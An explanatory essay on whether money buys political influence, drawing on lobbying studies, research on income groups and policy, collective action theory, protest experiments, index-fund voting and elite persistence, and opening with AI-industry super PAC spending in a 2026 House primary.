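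The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin credits Bores' rise to a backlash against the attacks, though $19 million of advertising supporting Bores is another good explanation.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. Leading the Future's $8 million may have affected which of them won the seat, but it probably had no direct effect on how the district's representative will vote on AI, which is presumably what the donors cared about.

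### Spending as a threat

Industry strategists argue that, despite this poor record, the money influences politicians who are watching. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these campaigns are partly a signal to other politicians. Bores himself had warned before the vote that the attacks would deter lawmakers from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

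A threat can be much cheaper than a campaign. Suppose that 100 lawmakers would each like to oppose an industry, but will back down if doing so lowers their chance of re-election by more than one percentage point. They expect the industry's fund to target one opponent in ten, and think that an attack lowers a politician's chance by 20 points. Opposition therefore lowers each lawmaker's chance by two points on average, and all 100 back down. The fund has changed 100 votes without buying an advertisement. If the lawmakers come to believe that an attack lowers their chance by only five points, the average reduction is half a point and nobody backs down, although the fund has as much money as before.

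The example shows why big public defeats hurt a fund. After Brown lost in 2024, Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career." Brown's return makes that claim much less believable.

Other politicians have defied the industry and won. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs and won election to the state senate. Axios concluded that challenging the industry isn't politically toxic. But lawmakers who expect to lose such a fight have good reason to avoid it, so politicians like Fiefia and Lasher are a selected group. Their wins show that the threat doesn't deter everyone, but not how many bills were never introduced because of it.

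The Clarity Act, which would have created the regulatory framework the crypto industry wanted, is a better test. The Senate blocked it in September 2026, when the industry still had its reputation from 2024 and about $260 million in campaign funds. Fear of the industry's spending was not enough to pass the bill, but it may still have discouraged senators from proposing harsher rules, since avoiding a fight is easier than voting for something one dislikes.

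The French evidence on deterrence is mixed. Incumbents were less likely to run when the repayment rules lowered their chances of winning, so politicians do respond to their expected odds, as deterrence requires. But Bekkouche and colleagues found that when incumbents had more to spend for reasons outside their control, they faced more challengers, and those challengers spent more. However, French campaigns are much smaller than American ones, and no French candidate faces the threat of a $64 million attack.

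The midterms have created a chance to test whether lawmakers supported the crypto industry because they feared its spending. Crypto groups had roughly $90 million left, but White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear that money. If fear was keeping lawmakers on the industry's side, returning members from close districts should move away from it in the new Congress, and members from safe districts should move less. If neither group moves, the lawmakers probably agreed with the industry already, or its donations were buying access to them.

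## Does lobbying money win policy?

Between elections, interest groups try to influence policy by lobbying officials for or against particular decisions. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) estimate that American groups spend about $2 billion a year on federal lobbying, compared with about $500 million in campaign contributions per two-year election cycle. In their sample of lobbying issues, the side with more money won only about half the time. Other studies find that companies earn large returns on lobbying. Both findings can be right, because a small increase in the chance of winning can be worth far more than the lobbying costs.

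### Ninety-eight issues

Famous lobbying battles make a poor sample, because people remember the spectacular successes. Baumgartner and colleagues instead drew a random sample from the reports that lobbying organizations must file by law. An organization reports separately on each policy area it works on, so the sample favored the busiest organizations. They then asked an in-house lobbyist at each organization to name the federal issue he or she had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to what Medicaid paid clinical social workers in nursing facilities.

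The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials to identify who was on each *side*, meaning everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. Typically one side wanted a change and another defended the *status quo*, the policy already in place. For each side, the researchers added up lobbying spending, campaign contributions, members, finances and the number of lobbyists who had recently been government officials. They scored a side by whether it got all, some or none of what it wanted, after two years and again after four.

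After four years, policy was exactly the same on 58 of the 98 issues. It had changed modestly on 13 and significantly on 27.

A campaign for change can fail even with almost no opposition. Nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish a 3% tax on phone bills that Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. They had plenty of money, a former White House counsel working for them and a popular cause. The House passed their bill with only two votes against, but the Senate had other priorities and ran out of time. By the next Congress the budget surplus was gone, and the proposal died in committee.

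The table shows how often the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | Issues compared | Side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Members | 64 | 53% |
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Business finances | 37 | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Allies in the White House or party leadership | 31 | 45% |

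Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, these splits would be more like 80–20, or at least 60–40. Their data rule out 80–20 but not 60–40, because with only 64 issues, a win rate of 52% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 64%.

They also combined ten measures into one index of each side's resources, which had a correlation of 0.08 with success. If half of all sides were rich and half of all sides won, that correlation would mean that rich sides won 54% of the time and poor ones 46%. The estimate isn't statistically significant, so the true gap could be zero.

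### Why the richer side often loses

*Lobbying and Policy Change* explains the gap between resources and outcomes mainly by the fact that opposing sides usually have similar resources. A strong push for change alarms the people who would lose from it, and they recruit their own allies. Even if only money mattered, and each side's chance of winning equaled its share of the money, a side with 52% of the money would win 52% of the time, so closely matched sides would each win about half the time.

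A better test would use issues where one side had far more resources, but only 19 of the 98 fit that description. On 12 of these, the richer side wanted change, and policy changed on five. On the other seven, the richer side defended existing policy, and policy stayed the same on six. The richer side therefore won 11 of the 19. If resources had made no difference and policy had changed as often as in the full sample, the richer side would have won about nine. A difference of two issues could easily be due to chance.

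The researchers' statistical model suggests a larger effect than the table of win rates does. Among sides seeking change, one at the 20th percentile of resources relative to its opponents has a 17% chance of getting at least some of that change within two years, compared with 32% for one at the 80th percentile. For defenders of the status quo, the corresponding chances of success are 76% and 94%. Over four years, the effect weakens for defenders and disappears for challengers.

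The president's position had a larger effect than money did. In the same model, defenders had an 88% chance of keeping existing policy for two years if the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was.

An organization's own wealth is an especially poor guide to its success, because rich and poor groups are often on the same side. For example, PhRMA, the drug industry's wealthy trade association, opposed a proposal to allow generic AIDS drugs for Africa without payment to the patent holders. ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists, supported it. PhRMA had few allies and ACT UP had many, so the difference in resources was much smaller between the two sides than between the two groups. Congress dropped the proposal, but President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

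Existing policy may also already reflect earlier wins by the rich. Suppose student loan policy can range from 0, which is best for students, to 100, which is best for banks, and past lobbying has moved it to 80. If later proposals are equally likely to move it two points up or down, the banks win only half the new disputes, but policy stays close to 80. A researcher who counts wins would conclude that banks and students are equally powerful.

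When Baumgartner and colleagues were writing, banks made many student loans at a profit while the federal government guaranteed repayment. Congress had repeatedly left this arrangement alone, but ended it in 2010. This fits the pattern in the 98 issues they studied, where change was uncommon but usually large.

The argument about past victories is plausible, but it could be used to explain away any failure of money to predict results. Researchers can test it by comparing the level of policy with the balance of resources, as Bradley and colleagues did with welfare benefits. They can also follow the same issues for longer, as Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues do in *“Lobbying and Policy Change” 20 years later*, which returns to the 98 issues to examine whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups. If the argument is right, most of the original winners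 should still be ahead.

### Small changes in the odds

Suppose a company spends $1 million on lobbying for a provision that would be worth $500 million to it, and this raises the chance of passage from 10% to 10.5%. The extra half a percentage point is worth 0.005 × $500 million, or $2.5 million on average. After subtracting the $1 million spent, the company gains an average of $1.5 million, a return of 150%, even though its lobbying changes the result only once in 200 attempts. A study of 98 issues could not reliably detect an effect this small, because its margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about ten percentage points.

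Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, found much the same combination in real data. She studied all federal energy legislation in the 2007–08 Congress and the energy industry's lobbying. Spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy became law, but the average return on it was over 130%. An LSE summary of her research puts the effect at a 0.05 percent greater chance of passage. If that means 0.05 percentage points, a policy must be worth about $460 million to a company that spends $100,000 on lobbying for the company to earn a 130% return. Federal energy laws can easily involve sums of that size.

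Kang's estimate comes from a model of how companies choose their spending, so it depends on the model being roughly right. It is also an average. The first $100,000 may pay for a lobbyist who gets a provision into a draft bill, while the next $100,000 adds very little. This could explain why companies don't spend far more on lobbying despite its high average returns.

Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, measured lobbying success by how much tax a company paid. They used data on all American firms with public financial statements and found that firms that lobbied more in one year had lower effective tax rates in the next. For the average firm that lobbied, a 1% increase in lobbying spending was associated with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower.

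For a company with $1 billion in profits and a lobbying budget of $1 million, the estimate would mean that an extra $10,000 of lobbying saved $5–16 million in tax. The estimate can't hold for larger increases, because raising the budget by 30% would then cut the tax rate by 15 to 48 percentage points, and the federal corporate rate at the time was only 35%. Part of the relationship may also be a selection effect, since companies that expect a valuable tax break have good reason to hire lobbyists. The true return could be far lower than the estimate and still be very high.

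Lobbying may also work unusually well on taxes. A tax break for one company costs each taxpayer so little that hardly anyone organizes against it. The lobbyist doesn't face the evenly matched opponents that Baumgartner and colleagues found on most issues, and may get at least part of the tax break.

The effect of lobbying money can also depend on which side spends it. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports on research into a major 2009 American climate bill that never became law. Lobbying by firms that expected to lose money from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain. Opponents had the easier task because they only had to stop the bill from passing.

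### Getting a meeting

Campaign donations may help lobbyists by getting officials to listen. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with a randomized experiment. CREDO, a liberal advocacy group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members from their districts. All the members had donated to political campaigns, but CREDO revealed this only to some randomly chosen offices.

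Only 2.4% of the offices made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available when they believed they would be meeting ordinary constituents, according to a news report quoted by Election Law Blog. The figure was 12.5% when they knew the visitors were donors. Which offices knew was random, so the information about donations must have caused the difference. Kalla and Broockman point out that these were typical donors, and suspect that big donors get meetings much more easily.

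The experiment doesn't show why officials preferred donors. They may have wanted more donations, but Kalla and Broockman, quoted by ThinkProgress, say officials could also expect donors to be better informed or more likely to vote. The experiment also doesn't show that a meeting changes what a member of Congress does. Even when offices knew about the donations, seven in eight did not make anyone at that level available.

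Outcomes on the 98 lobbying issues suggest that access to powerful people is often not enough to win. The average business had more than twice as many allies in the White House and party leadership as the average citizen group. Yet the side with more of these allies won only 45% of the time, probably because important issues attract powerful people to both sides. Having more allies among committee leaders and senior department officials was correlated with success, but only weakly (below 0.2). Many of these officials favored the same policy from the start, so donations or meetings did not necessarily win their support.

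### Whose opinions does policy follow?

Rich people could have influence without hiring a lobbyist if politicians care more about their opinions. The best-known test of this uses a dataset that the political scientist Martin Gilens built from old surveys, covering 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. For each one, Gilens estimated support among Americans at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

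Gilens and Benjamin Page analyzed these data in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They concluded that economic elites and interest groups can shape policy but that less well-off Americans "have essentially no influence over what their government does," as they put it in a reply to critics on Election Law Blog.

It is hard to separate the groups' influence because they mostly want the same things. Policy support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles has a correlation of 0.94. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulated data to argue that Gilens and Page's method can badly underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens. Gilens and Page dispute that his simulated data resemble theirs.

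Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) took a simpler approach in *When do the Rich Win?* and counted majorities. Most rich people and most middle-income people were on the same side for 1,594 of the 1,779 policies. The table shows the outcomes for the other 185.

| | Adopted | Not adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in favor, middle against | 40 | 67 | 37% |
| Middle in favor, rich against | 20 | 58 | 26% |

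The rich got their way on 98 of the 185 disputed proposals and the middle on 87, a 53–47 split. Branham and colleagues conclude that the rich have only a slight advantage. But the rich wanted a change more often than the middle did, and most proposals failed. If every proposal had had the same chance of adoption, about 32%, the rich would have won only 87 disputes. They therefore won 11 more than they would have if nobody's opinion had mattered.

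Of the policies that passed with the support of the rich and against the wishes of the middle class, Branham and colleagues classed 15 as conservative and eight as liberal. One of the liberal policies was access to the abortion pill RU-486.

The 1,594 agreements don't show that middle-income Americans have influence. In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens makes much the same point as Barry did about power, that a group can get what it wants without influencing anyone. Gilens was replying to the political scientist Peter Enns, whose *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* had found that even where the two groups' support differed, policy ended up about where it would have if politicians had followed the middle and ignored the affluent.

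Gilens tried to separate the groups by looking only at policies where their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026) has since argued, in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, that this method produces *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. The table gives an invented example.

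| Who likes the proposals more | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The rich | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Among the proposals that the rich like more, and also among those that the poor like more, 20 points more support from either group goes with a 10-point higher chance of adoption. But when all four rows are combined, only the rich seem to influence adoption. The average chance of adoption climbs from 20% to 40% as their support grows, but is 30% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favor.

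Perhaps only the rich do matter, though. In every row, the chance of adoption is five points plus half the support among the rich, which is what would happen if politicians ignored the poor completely. But the numbers would fit just as perfectly if politicians responded equally to both groups and something else helped the proposals that the rich prefer.

Enns accepts that Gilens's data can't show whether policy responds more to one income group than to another. He also found that proposals were more likely to become law when the affluent liked them more than other groups did. In the blog exchange *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), he was pressed on whether this leaves Gilens's conclusion roughly intact. He answered that any such advantage would work through a completely different mechanism. The mechanism matters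 for understanding politics, but it might make little difference to a poor person whose preferred policies rarely pass.

The data are also of little use for studying the very wealthy. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Page and Gilens suspect that much of the influence they detected belongs to multimillionaires and billionaires, but surveys rarely reach such people. Testing Winters's Material Power Index against policy would require data on a wealthier group.

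Studies outside the United States disagree as well. Schakel (2021), on the Netherlands, and Mathisen (2022), on Norway, used Gilens's approach and found that policy responded much more to the affluent. Private campaign money plays a much smaller role in both countries, so either the affluent have influence for some other reason, or the studies share the flaw that Enns describes. Enns also cites research, including Elkjær and Klitgaard (2024), in which results vary with the policy and the party in power, and policy sometimes follows the middle or even the bottom of the income distribution more closely.

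The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile Gilens's findings with those on lobbying. It argues that a small top tier of interest groups has real influence, while the total resources on each side cancel out. Baumgartner and colleagues provide evidence against this, at least for new disputes. They counted how many groups on *Fortune*'s list of the 25 most powerful lobbies were on each side and found no relationship with success. On 17 of the issues, groups from the list opposed each other.

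### What counts as winning

The studies also reach different results because they define winning differently. Suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry $500 million. The industry lobbies to block it and gets a weaker rule that costs $100 million. A study of whether the rule passed would record a defeat. Baumgartner and colleagues would probably record a partial success. A study of company profits, like the one on taxes, would find that the industry had saved $400 million. Gilens excluded the 84 partly adopted policies among the 1,863 in his data. If rich groups are especially good at getting compromises, all the simpler measures will understate their influence.

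None of these methods can include a proposal that nobody made. Kang notes that the presence of well-equipped interest groups in Washington might keep some policies off the congressional agenda, and the fear of campaign funds could do the same. Her data don't include an energy bill that no legislator dares to introduce. Gilens's data miss such abandoned proposals, as well as obscure favors like a tax break written for a single company, because pollsters are unlikely to ask about them.

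Baumgartner and colleagues looked for such gaps by comparing their issues with the problems that Americans named in Gallup polls. The public worried most about crime, the economy, international affairs and education, while the lobbyists worked mainly on health, the environment, transportation and banking. None of the 98 issues was about raising the minimum wage or expanding unemployment benefits. The organizations that supplied the issues were also richer than the others involved in them. Money may therefore have more influence on which questions Congress considers than on how it answers them, although people who name the country's biggest problem to a pollster aren't necessarily asking for a new law.

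Money can also affect how hard a politician works for a cause, which voting records don't measure. One lobbyist told the researchers that an ally in Congress voted the right way on a bill but "did not twist arms" and refused to lead the fight because he wanted to raise money from business, especially high-tech companies.

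## Why do large groups with large combined resources often lose?

On every issue Baumgartner and colleagues studied, at least one organization already had a lobbyist at work, but many people with a stake in policy never organize to lobby. In 1958 the political scientist Robert Dahl, criticizing claims that a small elite ran the United States, argued that a group's effectiveness depends on its *potential for unity* as well as its *potential for control*.

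Potential for control is how likely a group would be to get its way if its members agreed and acted together. Potential for unity is how likely they are to do that. If we treat both as probabilities, a group that would win 90% of the time when united, but unites 10% of the time, wins by its own efforts 9% of the time. A group that would win 40% of the time when united, and unites 80% of the time, wins 32% of the time. Adding up members' resources measures potential for control at best, so it overstates the power of any group that finds it hard to act together.

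### A million consumers and ten firms

Dahl's elites might fail to unite because they disagree. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why even people who agree completely may fail to unite.

Suppose an import quota would cost a million consumers $10 each and earn ten firms $1 million each, so each side has $10 million at stake. If every $1,000 of lobbying by either side changes the chance of getting the quota by half a percentage point, a dollar of lobbying is worth $50 to either side as a whole, but the person who pays may get very little of that.

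| | One firm | One consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the decision | $1 million | $10 |
| Contribution | $1 | $1 |
| Return to the contributor | $5 | $0.00005 |
| Return to the rest of the group | $45 | about $50 |

In an industry of ten firms, one firm gains by lobbying even if the other nine free ride. But a consumer who spends a dollar on lobbying loses almost all of it, however well they understand the situation.

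The contest success function gives an even more lopsided result. At m = 1, a side's spending depends on what a single member has at stake, as it did for the military allies who shared one side's effort. Each firm has $1 million at stake and each consumer has $10, so the firms win 99.999% of the time. The firms spend only about $10 in total, because the consumers together spend about a hundredth of a cent. If each side could act as one person, each would spend $2.5 million and the odds would be even. A researcher looking through lobbying reports would find almost no spending on this issue and might never learn that a million people had lost.

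Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) quote this and a similar argument about tariffs by Vilfredo Pareto, and distinguish two reasons for it. One person's free riding has a less noticeable effect in a large group, and each member of a larger group gets less when the group is competing for something it must divide, such as a fixed subsidy.

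### Magazines and organizers

Olson's main solution was the *selective incentive*, a benefit that only contributors receive. A consumers' association might charge $15 a year and send its members a magazine that they value at $20 and that costs $12 to produce. People join for the magazine, and the $3 left over from each of 100,000 members gives the association $300,000 to lobby against the quota. But a publisher that does no lobbying could sell the same magazine for $12, so the association needs an advantage that a rival can't copy, as unions have when they run unemployment insurance.

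Another solution is an organizer who puts in the time and money to get started, in return for a salary, a political career or the satisfaction of winning. Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that large groups have an advantage here because they are more likely to contain a critical mass of people with unusual interest and resources. If one person in 100,000 is willing to start a campaign, a million consumers will include about ten, while a group of 1,000 will probably have none.

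Organizers still have to get others involved, and recruiting isolated individuals may not be enough. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) used payments to get randomly chosen Hong Kong university students to attend one protest, and varied how many students in the same major and year received the offer. The payments raised attendance at later protests only when a large enough part of a student's social network had also received them. A campaign with a fixed budget might therefore do better to recruit most of one department than a few students from each.

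### When larger groups do better

Esteban and Ray challenge Olson's conclusion. In their model, several groups compete, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Members choose their own effort and may free ride. Whether Olson's conclusion holds depends on how quickly effort becomes more burdensome as a member contributes more.

If *a* is a member's effort and *v*(*a*) is its cost, the key quantity is

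α = *a* · *v*″(*a*) / *v*′(*a*).

α is the percentage by which the cost of one more unit of effort rises when effort rises by 1%. It is 0 if every hour or dollar costs the same as the one before, 1 if total cost rises with the square of effort, and 2 if total cost rises with the cube.

When α is above 1 at every level of effort, larger groups are more likely to win, even if they are competing for something that members must divide. When α is lower, larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones if

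θ ≥ 1 − α,

where θ is the fraction of each member's benefit that doesn't shrink as the group grows. (If α varies with effort, its lowest value goes into the formula.) For example, with α = 0.5 it is enough that half of what each member would gain is of this kind.

If a group competing for a fixed sum doubles in size, each member's reward halves, and members reduce their effort until the last unit costs half as much as before. At α = 0.5, each member cuts effort by 75%, so the group's total effort halves. At α = 1, the cut is 50% and the total stays the same. At α = 2, the cut is only 29%, so the total rises by 41%.

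Under these assumptions, the firms' chance of winning the quota dispute depends heavily on α. If the same effort is equally burdensome for a firm and a consumer, the firms' chance is 99.999% at α = 0, 98% at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 1 and 2% at α = 2. At high α, extra effort quickly becomes harder, so a million people who each do a tiny amount can beat ten who work very hard.

Esteban and Ray expect α to be high for people who contribute time, because time is limited, and for poor people who can't easily borrow. They use this to explain why campaigns over welfare or job training tend to involve large groups, while rich people seeking tax cuts or tariffs tend to form small ones. But equal costs are a generous assumption for the quota, since a firm can hire a second lobbyist for about the same price as the first.

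The model also assumes that the first moment of effort is no burden. Real consumers have to find out that the quota exists, which could easily take more time than $10 is worth. Pecorino and Temimi (2008), in *The Group Size Paradox Revisited*, add a small fixed cost of taking part and find that large groups fail again, provided the benefit is one that members have to divide. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, get a similar result for projects that need a set number of contributors. Even in the best case they consider, the chance of reaching that number falls as the group grows.

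A group can also win more often without its members being better off. Esteban and Ray show that when the prize must be divided completely, each member of a larger group gains less on average, whatever the group's chances of winning.

These models allow almost any relationship between group size and success, and in practice success need not steadily rise or fall with size. *Group Size and Collective Action* examines 21 villages in the Indian Himalayas that guard their community forests, and finds that medium-sized villages guarded them much better than small or large ones.

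### Groups of 4 to 100

In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) tested whether people contribute less simply because their group is larger. Their 1,908 subjects were students in groups of 4, 10, 40 or 100. In each of ten rounds, a student divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account paid its owner one cent. In one version, a token in the group account paid every member 0.3 cents, so contributing it cost the student 0.7 cents, whatever the others did. The contributed token paid a total of 1.2 cents to a group of four and 30 cents to a group of 100.

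With this return, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger fraction of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. When the group account paid each member 0.75 cents, group size had no discernible effect. Most of the experiments ran over several weeks and rewarded participants with extra course credit, but contributions were even higher in three experiments that paid groups of 40 in cash.

The groups of 100 still put 30–40% of their tokens into the group account in the later rounds. This probably understates students' willingness to cooperate, because the software entered a zero for the 35–45% of members who missed a round. But cooperation tended to decline over time. In two experiments where groups of 10 played 40 rounds instead of 10, average contributions fell from 57.5% to 6.8%.

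Isaac and colleagues kept each person's return fixed as the group grew, but Olson was mostly concerned with cases where people get almost nothing back from their own contribution. When they cut the return to 0.03 cents in groups of 40, contributions decayed much as they had in small groups at 0.3 cents. The consumer's return in the quota example is 600 times smaller still. But *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports that groups of up to 100 could still provide a public good when one member's contribution had an almost negligible effect. Together these experiments are good evidence that size alone doesn't ruin cooperation, but much weaker evidence that a million strangers would pay to fight a quota.

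### News that others will march

In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied Hong Kong's pro-democracy march of July 1, 2016. Before the march, they asked students at one university to guess what share of the others in the study planned to go. The day before it, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17%, which changed their guesses.

| | Expected turnout after the news | Marched, among those told | Marched, among those not told |
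|---|---|---|---|
| Students who had guessed too low | up 4.5 points | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Students who had guessed too high | down 9.5 points | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

Students who learned that more people planned to march than they had guessed were less likely to go themselves, and students who learned that fewer planned to were more likely to go. This is what Olson's theory predicts if students thought of a big march as a public good. But only 37 of the 1,234 students marched at all, and the effect among those who had guessed too low is only weakly significant. Cantoni and colleagues also suggest other explanations. Students expected a larger march to carry a higher risk of a crackdown, and marching in a small crowd may be a better way to show commitment.

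Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, argue that the results could even fit people joining when others do. The students earned a bonus if their guess was within two percentage points of the truth, which rewards naming the most likely figure rather than the average of the possibilities. Someone might think 14% the most likely turnout but, because a huge march is possible, expect 27% on average. Hearing "17%" would raise that person's stated guess but lower the turnout they expect on average. This could explain the results for students who had guessed too low. It doesn't easily explain the larger effect among students who had guessed too high, whose guesses averaged about 36%. If they too allowed for a huge march, the news would have lowered both their stated guess and the turnout they expected on average.

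In *Free-Riding for Future*, Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) studied 1,510 potential climate protesters in Germany and found the same pattern as Cantoni and colleagues. Expecting turnout to be one percentage point higher made the average person 0.67 percentage points less likely to take part.

*Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) found both responses in two other German protests. The researchers recruited supporters of the far-right AfD party and of the left-wing counterprotests against it, and randomly showed them high or low expert forecasts of turnout. A high forecast for their own side made right-wing supporters 6.1 points less likely to say they would protest, but left-wing supporters 5.8 points more likely. The size of the opposing protest made no difference to either group.

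Hager and colleagues think social motives outweighed free riding on the left. Left-wing supporters knew more people who had protested, enjoyed protests more, and could expect approval from most of society. This explanation is tentative, and the results mainly concern intentions, since few people sent in photos to prove they attended. But if the explanation is right, two groups with equal numbers and money can differ greatly in potential for unity because of friendships and music, which no resource index includes.

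### Who watches the managers?

Shareholders have some of the strongest formal powers of any large group, since they own the company and can vote out its board. But in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued that managers who owned little of the stock were gaining control of large American companies because ownership had spread among so many people.

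Suppose a $10 billion company has a million shareholders with $10,000 each, and its managers are about to waste $100 million on an ill-judged acquisition. Replacing the board first would cost $5 million. Shareholders would gain $95 million overall, but one who paid for the campaign alone would spend $5 million to save $100. Even spending an afternoon reading the accounts may not be worth it, because one vote in a million is so unlikely to change the result. A shareholder with 10% of the company would save $10 million and should be willing to pay for the campaign, while the others would gain $90 million for free.

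Unlike the consumers, unhappy shareholders can sell. If enough of them do, the share price falls, and an outsider may buy the company cheaply and replace its managers. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart pointed out in 1980 that free riding can obstruct this too. Each small shareholder would rather keep their shares and benefit from the new management, so they refuse to sell for less than the shares will be worth after the company improves, which leaves the buyer with no profit.

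Index funds have since gathered many of the scattered votes. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list such as the S&P 500, and the firm that runs it usually votes on its investors' behalf. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that three such firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. In the example, the three firms together would have as many votes as 250,000 shareholders had before.

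Index fund firms have much less reason to spend money on monitoring than their size suggests. If a fund holds 8% of a company, preventing a $100 million loss there saves the fund's investors $8 million. With an annual fee of 0.05%, the firm running the fund earns an extra $4,000 a year. Rival funds that follow the same index gain just as much per share, so the effort doesn't attract customers either. The position of activist investors has changed more. An activist who buys 2% of the company and does the research can now try to persuade three large voters instead of a million small ones.

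The savers in these funds still hold the economic stake, but fund managers decide how to cast most of the votes. Some firms have started to let investors choose a voting policy, which gives the decision back to people who have little reason to study it. Counting who owns the economic stake in American companies would not reveal either change.

### Powerless without a master

Keith Dowding warns against assuming that the losing consumers and shareholders are victims of someone else's power. He argues that a group can be powerless simply because it has a collective action problem, even if nobody dominates it, and he calls the inference from powerlessness to domination the *blame fallacy*. People who benefit from the group's failure may have done nothing to cause it, in which case he describes them as lucky rather than powerful.

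One can tell the two situations apart by asking what would happen if the supposed dominator stopped interfering. If the firms in the quota example stopped lobbying, the consumers would still be unorganized. If the firms had instead been threatening to sue anyone who started a consumers' association, the consumers might well organize once the threats stopped. The distinction matters because an organizer or a selective incentive can help in the first case but may just become another target in the second.

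Hong Kong has had both free riding and repression. In 2003 about 500,000 people marched against a national security bill, and the government withdrew it. In 2016 only 26,000 marched on the same date, and the experiment suggests that some of those who stayed home were leaving the protest to others. In 2020 Beijing imposed a security law with severe penalties, and in 2024 Hong Kong's legislature passed its own version of the 2003 bill with no mass march against it. Free riding is a poor explanation for the lack of protest when organizers face prison. Measured by the number of citizens, the public's power would have been about the same in all these years.

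Whether an unorganized group's resources should count as power depends on how hard it would be to combine them. The marchers of 2003 had the numbers before anyone organized them, and those numbers were already a form of power in the sense that a government would have been mistaken to ignore them because the streets were quiet. But it would be misleading to say the million consumers have $10 million worth of influence when none of them has a reason to spend the first dollar. Their combined holdings set an upper limit on what they could do, and the difficulty of organizing them determines how far below that limit they are likely to stay. An index fund can increase a group's power by making it easier to organize, and a security law can reduce it by making organizing harder, without any change in what the members own.

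## Why do old elites keep power after the rules change?

After the American Civil War, Black men in the South gained freedom and the vote. They made up about half of the potential electorate in some states, so anyone who measured power by votes would have expected a large change in policy. Instead, white landowners used violence, intimidation and new voting rules to take the vote away in practice, and kept the plantations running with badly paid workers who had little schooling and few ways to leave.

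*De jure power* is power that rules and offices assign to someone, such as the freedmen's right to vote. *De facto power* rests on wealth, force, organization or knowledge, regardless of the rules. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) presents a model in which an elite that loses de jure power has reason to acquire more de facto power, sometimes enough to cancel the reform's effect.

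### Paying to cancel a reform

In the model, an elite and a much larger group of workers compete for control every year. The winner decides whether employers may hold wages down and whether the next year will be democratic.

Suppose 10 landowners employ 1,000 workers, each of whom produces $1,000 of crops a year. In a competitive labor market, the workers receive all of it. If the landowners control policy, they can keep wages low, for instance by stopping workers from moving away. Suppose this wastes a tenth of the output and leaves the workers with 60% of the rest. Each worker then loses $460 a year and each landowner gains $36,000. Because each worker has much less at stake than each landowner, workers free ride, and only the landowners spend money on gaining power.

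The workers still have some power because of their numbers. Their ability to organize varies unpredictably from year to year, and democracy adds a fixed amount to it. The landowners win if

φ × (their total spending) ≥ ω + η,

where φ is the power that a dollar buys, ω is the workers' strength that year, and η is the advantage that democracy gives them (zero outside a democracy).

The table shows an example with φ = 1 and η = $8,000. In this example, ω follows an exponential distribution that starts at −$10,000 and has a mean of $2,000, and landowners value next year's income at 90% of this year's.

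| | Landowners' total spending | Landowners' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| No democracy | $3,400 | 67% |
| Democracy, if they spent the same | $3,400 | 36% |
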